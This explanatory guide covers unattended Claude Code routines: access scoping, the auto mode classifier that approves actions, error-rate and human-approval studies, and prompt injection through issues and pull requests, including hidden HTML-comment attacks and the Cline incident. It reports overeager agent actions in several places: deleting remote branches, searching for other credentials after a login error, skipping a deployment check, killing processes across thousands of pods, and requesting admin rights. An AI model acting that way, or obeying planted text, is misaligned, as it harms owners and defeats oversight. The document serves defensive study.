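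Commits and pull request descriptions from a cloud session end with a link to that session, where people can see what happened, though a user can turn these links off. Slack messages and reports don't get the link automatically, so the prompt has to ask Claude to include it. The link is worth including for any routine that posts where colleagues might act on the message, since they may otherwise assume that the owner has read it.

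Some software also acts on comments posted under the owner's name. Atlantis, for example, changes cloud infrastructure when an authorized person leaves a particular comment on a pull request. Anthropic warns that auto-fix, a feature in which Claude responds to review comments and failed tests, can trigger such tools because Claude posts its replies from the user's account. Claude could therefore change infrastructure that the owner never gave it access to. A review routine that comments on pull requests presumably carries the same risk.

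A routine's access also changes when its owner's does. If the owner becomes an administrator of the repository, the next run has an administrator's rights, including any power to bypass branch rules. If the owner's GitHub connection lapses, Anthropic skips the runs and turns the routine off after 72 hours.

### Cutting down a nightly issue-sorting routine

Suppose a developer sets up Anthropic's backlog maintenance routine for an online shop. Every weeknight, Claude labels the new issues, assigns each to someone based on the code it concerns, and posts a summary to Slack. The developer has connected Linear, Slack and Google Drive, administers the repository, and can bypass its branch rules. In April, the developer put the password for a test database in the Default environment's variables, as Anthropic then suggested.

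With everything left as the form presents it, a run can do the following:

- read all of the shop's code, and push to any branch if Claude takes something in the prompt as a direction to do so;
- contact every domain on the default allowlist, and install packages from public registries;
- read the test database's password;
- read and change whatever the connectors expose in Linear, Slack and Drive;
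- do all of this in the developer's name.

Sorting issues takes much less. Claude needs to read the code to work out who should handle each issue, and it needs to write to Linear. It has no reason to push code, install anything or open Drive. The developer could make these cuts:

| Cut | Accident it prevents | Cost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Remove the Drive connector | Claude edits a shared document while looking for background on an issue | None |
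| Use a new environment with no variables | Claude prints the variables while investigating a bug and copies the password into the summary | One more environment to maintain |
| Set that environment's network to None | Claude tries to reproduce a bug and installs a package with a mistyped name | Claude can't reproduce bugs that need extra packages |
| Protect `main` and the release branches, with no bypass for the developer | Claude sees an easy fix and pushes it straight to `main` | The developer's own urgent fixes need a pull request |
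| Remove the Slack connector | Claude posts the summary to a customer channel | The team has to read the summary somewhere else |

The first two cuts are easy to recommend. Setting the network to None suits this routine well because GitHub and the connectors still work without it. A routine that runs tests would usually need more network access.

Removing Slack is harder to justify. It would prevent one kind of accident, but the team also needs the Slack summary to notice others, such as Claude assigning forty issues to the wrong person. Keeping Slack and naming the channel in the prompt is probably better, although a prompt instruction is weaker than a setting. Similarly, adding "don't push any code" to the prompt makes a push less likely, but only the GitHub rule would block one.

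None of these restrictions on access protects the issues themselves. The routine needs permission to change labels and assignments in Linear, and with that permission Claude could mislabel the whole backlog in one night. A developer watching the run would have stopped it after a few wrong labels.

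## How actions are approved without a person

Limiting what a run can access doesn't determine which of the remaining actions Claude should take. In April 2026, Anthropic documented no substitute for a developer's answers to permission prompts during a run, and it still documented none in July.

By November, Anthropic had filled that gap with auto mode, so a classifier could refuse an action that the routine's settings allowed. The owner still doesn't choose a permission mode when creating a routine. If the organization has turned auto mode off, or the chosen model doesn't support it, the run keeps the mode it launched in. If that mode is stricter, the run might stop at the first command that needs approval.

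Auto mode is slightly older than routines. Anthropic introduced it on March 24 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) as a research preview for Team subscribers, and made it generally available on July 10. It was meant for developers who had been turning off permission prompts altogether with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

### The order of decisions

Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic documents a fixed order, in which the first matching step decides.

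Claude Code first checks the permission rules written by the user or organization. A deny rule blocks the action and an allow rule lets it through. An ask rule prompts for permission even in auto mode, so a routine that triggers one waits. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any shell command or any Python script, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply.

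Next, Claude Code lets through read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies allowing these edits by saying that people can review them through version control. But edits to protected files, which configure git, the shell or Claude Code itself, go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them. These files include `.mcp.json`, which adds tool servers to a routine.

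The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and connector actions. One exception is a command to delete the home directory, the working directory or the root of the file system. When Claude Code runs in auto mode outside a terminal, it denies such a command by default without consulting the classifier.

In the checkout example, where an alert at 3 a.m. starts a run, the default rules would probably work out as follows.

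| Action | What decides | Outcome |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Search the code and recent commits | Read-only action | Allowed |
| Edit the checkout code | Edit in the working directory | Allowed |
| Install a package that the project already lists | Classifier | Allowed |
| Change the structure of the production database to test a theory | Classifier | Blocked |
| Push the fix to a `claude/` branch and open a draft pull request | Classifier | Allowed |
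| Merge the pull request before anyone has approved it | Classifier | Blocked |

### How the classifier judges an action

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action goes ahead. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through it before giving a final answer, so that harmless actions flagged in the first stage can still be approved. In March, Anthropic ran the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by November the default was Sonnet 5.

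The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification can't sway the decision. It also removes the results of tool calls because they can contain hostile text. A separate probe scans those results before Claude reads them. If Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the ID in a query or made it up, because it doesn't see the query's results.

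From this material the classifier works out what the action would do and whether the user authorized it. An action that merely helps with the user's goal doesn't count as authorized. Anthropic gives four steps for settling conflicts:

1. A hard deny rule always blocks. The built-in one covers sending private data outside.
2. A soft deny rule blocks unless one of the next two steps applies.
3. An allow rule can make an exception to a soft deny rule.
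4. A user's explicit request for that exact action overrides any remaining soft deny rule.

Under the fourth step, the instruction "force-push this branch" authorizes a force push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

Claude can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works from instructions Claude writes. Those instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything Claude asked for would look authorized. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the subagent starts, then checks each of the subagent's actions and its final report.

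### What the classifier blocks

In March the classifier had more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic sorted into four groups. The first covers destroying data or sending it outside, and the second covers weakening security, for example by turning off logging. The third covers things Claude has no reason to trust, such as code from an unfamiliar repository. The fourth covers bypassing review and interfering with other people's work.

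Anthropic illustrates the rules with cases adapted from an internal incident log. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches." Claude listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local copies. In another case, Claude hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. In a third, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and Claude tried again with an option that skipped the check.

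Anthropic calls such behavior overeager because Claude was trying to finish the job and went further than the user would have approved. Unattended runs seem especially prone to the second case. If a login expires overnight, Claude can't ask the developer for a new one, and looking for another credential may seem like the only way to finish.

Those cases illustrate what auto mode is designed to stop, but they aren't records of actual blocks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In the largest, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In a smaller one, a user asked for read-only access to billing, but Claude tried to assign a role with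 full administrative control.

By November the classifier's list of blocked actions had grown to several dozen. The additions that matter for routines include posting comments that other software, such as Atlantis, treats as commands, and printing a live password into a transcript or file.

Anthropic loosened its rule on direct pushes. In March, it gave pushing directly to `main` as an example of bypassing review, but by November it allowed pushes to any branch of the working repository by default, including the main one. The classifier still blocks force pushes, checks the content for secrets, and separately judges pushes to branches with names like `production`. It probably wouldn't stop the changelog routine described earlier from pushing to `main`, so the routine's owner needs a branch rule on GitHub or a permission rule in Claude Code to prevent that.

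The classifier also isn't designed to catch ordinary mistakes. If Claude assigns forty issues to the wrong person, the classifier is unlikely to block the assignments, because each one is a permitted kind of change that fits the task.

### Why a saved prompt doesn't count as consent

In an attended session, a user can lift most blocks by telling Claude to go ahead. The message has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is too vague because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user makes it a standing one. Approval can't lift a hard deny rule, so a user who wants to send private data outside has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

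In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks, including a routine's saved prompt, as if a user had typed them. After the fix, these messages could no longer approve a pending action in auto mode. For example, suppose Claude had asked whether it could delete a set of old backups, and a scheduled message then arrived that read "continue with the cleanup." Before the fix, Claude Code might have treated that message as approval from a user who had read the question.

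By November, Anthropic had also explained why it doesn't count the saved prompt as consent. A trigger confirms only that an authorized session on the account stored the prompt earlier, not that anyone knows what Claude is about to do. Before approving a force push, a person can check the branch and accept what will be lost, which someone who wrote the prompt in April can't have done for a push in November.

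The classifier has a built-in rule on scheduled-task prompts. Users could accidentally remove it by replacing the default list of exceptions with their own until October 31, when Anthropic changed this so that the rule stays in place.

This makes some legitimate jobs harder to automate. Suppose a team wants a nightly routine to rebuild a branch called `partner-build` on top of the latest `main`, which requires a force push. A developer who typed that request during a session would clear the block, but the same request in a saved prompt shouldn't clear it. Claude might merge `main` into the branch instead, or leave the job undone and explain why. The owner could add a narrow allow rule for that command, since Claude Code applies such rules before it consults the classifier. But the rule would permit the force push every night, even if a colleague had put new work on the branch that afternoon.

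Prohibitions are easier to set in advance than permissions. If a user tells Claude "don't push," the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. It also reads `CLAUDE.md`, so a line like "never force push" guides both Claude and the classifier in every run. Anthropic still recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen, because the classifier can misinterpret written instructions.

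### Error rates

A classifier can block a harmless action or let a dangerous one through. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in March 2026.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

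The second stage reduces wrongful blocks by about 95%, but more than doubles the share of real overeager actions that get through. Long unattended runs are still hard to do without it, because with the first stage alone, a run with 200 tool calls would have about 17 wrongful blocks, close to the total of 20 at which auto mode stops and asks for a person.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to routines because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. It is also the least certain, because it is based on about 9 misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample contains no overeager actions that everyone overlooked.

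In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval. A request to "clean up the PR," for example, doesn't mention force-pushing. The classifier might make this mistake somewhat less often in routines, since a saved prompt can't serve as consent and users typically send no other messages during a run. But this is a guess, because the March tests predate routines.

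Later tests suggest that the classifier has improved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more information about the working environment, such as whether a repository is public. The share of all Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

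That total includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic before the changes. A separate set that Anthropic never had access to provides better evidence. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. If the miss rate there also started at 12%, it would have fallen to nearly 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

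The newest figure comes from a study Anthropic published in August, mainly to compare auto mode with human approvers. Auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The researchers considered these commands clearly dangerous, whereas many overeager actions are borderline.

The 17%, 7% and 11% come from different kinds of test, so they don't form a trend. Only Apollo's before-and-after comparison measures improvement directly. Still, given all three figures, it is reasonable to expect auto mode to miss about one dangerous action in ten, and perhaps more when the action looks like a sensible way to finish the job.

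### A month of nightly runs

A routine that makes 200 tool calls a night would make 6,000 in 30 nights. At a wrongful block rate of 0.4%, the classifier would block about 24 harmless actions, a little less than one a night. If the errors were independent, around 45% of nights would have none. The true number of wrongful blocks could be lower, because many of the calls would be file reads and edits that never reach the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether its sample included such calls.

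Missed dangerous actions depend on how often Claude attempts them, which Anthropic hasn't published for these tests. The expected number is

calls × attempts per call × share missed.

If Claude attempts one overeager action in every 1,000 calls, it will make 6 attempts a month. With a 17% miss rate, the classifier would miss about one of them (0.6 to 1.8 across the confidence interval). If Claude attempts only one in every 10,000 calls, the classifier would miss about one every ten months. The rate of attempts therefore matters much more than the exact miss rate, and a team can estimate it only by looking at what Claude tries to do in the team's own routines.

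The number of blocks is a poor way to judge the classifier. Under the first assumption, it would block about 5 overeager actions and 24 harmless ones in the month, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work." But at a wrongful block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 tool calls would include a denial even if none of the actions were dangerous.

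How much a missed action matters depends on what the routine can access. One a month may be tolerable in a routine that can only propose documentation changes, but it is much harder to accept in one with a key to the production database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### After repeated blocks

A run continues after a single block. Claude receives the refusal, usually with the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. So when the classifier blocks an action wrongly, Claude often only has to try again. But if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total during a session, auto mode stops relying on the classifier alone. Users can't change these thresholds.

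| Where Claude is working | What happens at the threshold |
| :- | :- |
| Attended session | Claude Code asks the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action |
| Routine on Anthropic's cloud | A permission prompt appears in the run's session and waits for an answer |
| `claude -p` with nothing connected to answer prompts | Claude Code refuses the action, and Claude keeps working |

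The behavior in the last row has changed. In March, a `claude -p` process ended when it reached the threshold, but by November it continued. A script written for the old behavior might expect repeated blocks to end the process, but Claude may now finish normally with part of the job undone. This affects only scripts that turn on auto mode, which `claude -p` doesn't use by default.

Waiting for a person makes more sense for a cloud run than for a script, because the owner can open the session, read what Claude was trying to do and answer. A dangerous action stays undone until a person has considered it, but a run that gets stuck at 2 a.m. may do nothing more until morning.

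At the March error rate, a run would almost never reach either threshold through unrelated mistakes. Three blocks in a row usually have a common cause. According to Anthropic, the cause is often that the classifier doesn't know about part of the company's infrastructure. By default, the classifier trusts only the working directory and the servers the repository is already connected to. If Claude needs to upload a report to the company's own storage, the classifier may treat it as external and block every attempt.

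The remedy is to describe the trusted services in ordinary sentences in Claude Code's settings. An administrator can do this for a whole organization. Individual users keep their entries in a file on their own computer, so a run on a fresh cloud machine may not have them. The classifier ignores such entries in a repository's settings, because otherwise anyone who could change the repository could also loosen the classifier's rules.

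The classifier can also fail to return a decision, for example because a request times out. Claude Code then denies the action instead of running it unchecked. This is safer, but a classifier outage could stop a routine from doing anything beyond reading and editing files.

Ask rules also make a run wait the first time Claude tries the action. A prompt before every push is an easy precaution when someone is at the keyboard, but in a nightly routine it could hold up the whole job, so a deny rule is usually better for anything the run doesn't need to do. On November 6, Anthropic added a setting that refuses any action that would otherwise wait for a person and lets Claude carry on. The release notes describe it only for terminal sessions and the agents they start, so it may not apply to cloud routines.

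## What human approval caught, and what its absence costs

Few developers read every command they approve, so a classifier that misses roughly one dangerous action in ten may be a reasonable substitute for their approval. Anthropic's data suggest that people answering permission prompts stopped very few dangerous actions, so an unattended run probably loses little protection without the prompts. The larger loss is that nobody is there to reject a bad plan, interrupt, or supply a fact missing from the saved prompt.

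### How people answered permission prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026, when it announced auto mode as the default for most subscribers, that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. It had reported 93% in March. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed, and 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Almost half of active command-line users had written their own allow rules for shell commands, many of which let Claude run any Python or Node script without asking.

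Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives. In the paper's illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 720 out of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer refused 7. A person doing that job would read about a hundred requests for each one worth refusing.

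Anthropic supports its interpretation by noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they are clearly willing to say no. But a plan gives a person much more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision. Even attentive users would probably reject plans more often than commands.

Developers' accounts suggest that inattention is part of the problem. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of being faster.

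People who check code carefully don't necessarily check actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents.

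Even an attentive person may not learn enough from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user would have to open the script to see what it does.

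### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

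The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6. The other two cells of the table below follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

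If a command ran only when both the person and the classifier allowed it, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding these reviewers to the classifier would raise the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but someone would have to answer every prompt.

The gain is small partly because the testers caught few commands and partly because they tended to catch the same ones as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too.

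The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to spot. Fatigue is the likely explanation, though the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random.

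For a routine, the 5% figure is probably the better comparison, because a job with 200 tool calls could easily produce more than 50 prompts in the Manual setting. If Claude attempted six dangerous actions a month, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who caught 5% of them would stop about one every three months, while auto mode would stop about five a month.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. It compares a system that sends a human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless requests, even though it appears to provide more oversight. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this argument.

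### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A developer whose own database is at risk would presumably catch more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that the testers caught, but would need more than six times that rate to match auto mode. Higher stakes also don't reliably make people careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

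Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it commissioned the study and published it in a product announcement. But separate research points the same way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Salerno and colleagues report that participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. The participants had no professional software background, so this is only indirect evidence about developers.

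The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode didn't get its high score that way, since it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test.

The choice of commands is a bigger limitation. Recognizing a clearly dangerous command takes no special knowledge of the project, because the danger is visible in the text. A developer's advantage is knowing, for example, that a colleague still needs an old branch or that the "test" database contains real customer records. The testers had no such knowledge of the test environment, so the study can't show how often a developer would catch a command that looks harmless to people who don't know the project.

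The classifier also does worse on less obvious cases. It missed 17% of real overeager actions in March. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from April, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate. An important reason was that auto mode lets Claude edit project files without consulting the classifier. A developer who knows the project might do better on such tasks, but might also approve actions without checking them.

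In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, it claimed that auto mode matches or outperforms manual review, but that claim is about typical users, so the two statements are compatible. Careful reviewers exist, since employees had refused some of the overeager actions in the March test.

### Harm in flagged sessions

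Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

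Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each had 100,000 sessions, 60 of which contained serious harm, and the systems flagged all 60. If they flagged 950 manual sessions in total and 2,500 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. This could happen if auto mode sessions were often flagged for attempts that had been blocked, because those sessions would add to the flagged total without containing any harm. Anthropic doesn't explain what causes a flag or how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

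Users also chose the mode themselves, possibly according to risk. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). If many others do the same, the most dangerous work ends up in the manual group and raises that group's harm rate, however well people review the work. People may also choose auto mode for longer sessions, which leave more time for something to go wrong, and this could bias the comparison in the other direction.

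The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but that doesn't solve either problem. The tester study is better evidence because people and the classifier judged the same commands. For routines, another problem is that many of the auto mode sessions probably had a user nearby. The 2.4% may therefore reflect users interrupting to prevent some harm, which can't be expected during a run at 2 a.m.

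### Interruptions and missing context

Developers step in mostly to keep the work on track. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions would help with such commands, but it would seldom stop Claude from editing the wrong module.

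Experienced users seem to rely on interruptions more than on approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% by the 750th session. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to around 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and Claude's next stop). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

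The same research used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In a routine, the context and corrections have to be in the prompt or the repository before the run starts, and slow, stuck or excessive runs need a time limit or some other check.

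*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford researchers of sessions that open-source developers had agreed to make public, found a similar interruption rate. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns. Much more often, they waited for Claude to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something didn't work. Counting both interruptions and later objections, users pushed back in about half of all turns.

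A routine normally gets one prompt and no follow-up, so nobody makes those corrections during the run. This doesn't mean that half of all runs go wrong, because many objections are minor. A routine's owner can also test and revise the prompt before relying on it, whereas people in a conversation often start with a rough request because they expect to refine it. The developers in SWE-chat were also early adopters who may be unusually demanding. Still, a prompt that works in conversation may depend partly on follow-up messages, so it isn't ready to run every night until it works without them.

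Better prompts can't include everything users want, because people often discover a preference only when they see an agent go against it. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and mentioned a brand only after they saw it choosing another. Likewise, the owner of the issue-sorting routine might not think to exclude people on vacation until Claude has assigned them work. The owner can then add that rule to the prompt, but the first night's assignments will already have gone out.

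Claude can also ask for missing information, though the two studies disagree about whether it does so more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Anthropic found that Claude's reasons for stopping included offering a choice between approaches (35%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for missing credentials or access (12%). If nobody is there to answer, Claude has to guess, leave part of the job undone or wait.

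Agents may need less human help as models improve. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the number may well be lower now. In SWE-chat, however, the interruption rate stayed stable over the eight months to September 2026, perhaps because users gave better models harder work.

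A person who is present doesn't always contribute independent judgment, either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners analyze data with a coding agent. For each of several decisions, the agent was secretly assigned by coin flip to favor one of two defensible options. On the analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible, but a developer who watches Claude choose an approach may accept it only because Claude argued for it.

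### Work that people still check by hand

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand can make sense even though its testers caught little. Someone who sits down to check one database change is probably more likely to read the command than someone answering a sixtieth prompt. The study's results are a reason to ask people about fewer actions, but they don't show that people can't judge the important ones.

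Companies that use auto mode make similar exceptions. Kunsman explained his by weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' pull requests before they go out. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they probably had better experiences than most, which makes their exceptions more informative than their praise.

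These exceptions are hard to carry over to a routine. Zhou can switch modes when Claude is about to comment on a colleague's work, but nobody is there to do that during a nightly run. The owner can have Claude write a draft for someone to send, or keep that job out of the routine. Zhou and Magnussen want a human check on the kind of work that the backlog and deployment-checking routines do.

Critics of auto mode mostly accept that constant prompts don't work. On his blog in August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Vonk had already chosen auto mode for his own work, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) he worried that a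 default also applies to people who have never thought about the choice.

In the study of 113 people supervising a simulated agent, some participants wrote plain-language rules before the agent started. Salerno and colleagues report that these rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask," which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. That option is of little use in a routine because nobody is there to answer.

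## When the trigger carries hostile text

Claude can do damage by mistake or because someone tricks it into doing so. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. This can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

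In an attended session, the attacker has to wait until a developer sends Claude to the planted text, and the developer may notice if Claude does something odd. An event trigger removes both obstacles. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request on a public repository, so if a routine runs on every new pull request, a stranger decides when the run starts and writes much of what Claude reads. The stranger can open the pull request at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and try again with different wording.

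A scheduled trigger is only partly safer. Nobody outside the team can start the nightly backlog routine, but if the issue tracker accepts public reports, anyone can file one and expect Claude to read it that night.

### How often people try it

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive in full. Most of it is in HTML comments, which don't appear on the rendered page. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a project's own agents for sorting issues, reviewing code or running CI jobs. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project's setup.

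One of the 43 was an issue opened in July 2026 in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Maintainers saw an ordinary bug report, but the project's agent for finding duplicate issues also received a hidden comment asking it to expose an access token.

When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing HTML comments before the model read the text stopped all of them.

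The true number of attacks is probably higher, because the search covered only hidden text. It would have missed a visible attack in an issue's title, which is where Cline, the victim of the best-known incident, was vulnerable. The average rate is also a poor guide to a popular project's risk, since attackers choose their targets.

### Three conditions that are dangerous together

Hostile text does serious harm only if the agent has the means to carry out what it asks for. Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two," under which an AI workflow should never have all three of these at once:

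- untrusted input, such as issues and pull requests from strangers;
- access to secrets or sensitive systems;
- a way to change things or send data out.

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same combination but concentrates on stolen credentials. Microsoft's version is more useful for routines because it also covers write access, and an attacker who can get Claude to push code to a release branch doesn't need to steal anything.

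A routine that reviews pull requests on a public repository has to read strangers' text and post comments that anyone can read. An attacker could use those comments to send data out even if the environment's network access is set to None. The owner can, however, mostly remove the second condition, access to private data, by attaching only the public repository, dropping every connector and using an environment with no stored values. An attacker who took over such a run would find little to steal, though the owner would still need branch rules on GitHub to prevent unwanted pushes. If the owner attaches a private repository to give Claude more context, a stranger could try to get private code quoted in a review comment.

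All three conditions often occur together. Fendley and colleagues built a system that analyzes automated workflows and tests whether outside text can take over their agents. It examined 112,568 GitHub workflows and found 4,174 that it could hijack, usually to leak credentials. The affected tools included the official GitHub Actions for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. The tests ran on private copies with fake secrets. The listed examples used models that were old by November, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the attacks might succeed less often against newer ones.

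### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers set up a GitHub workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that Claude could run shell commands while handling it. The issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt.

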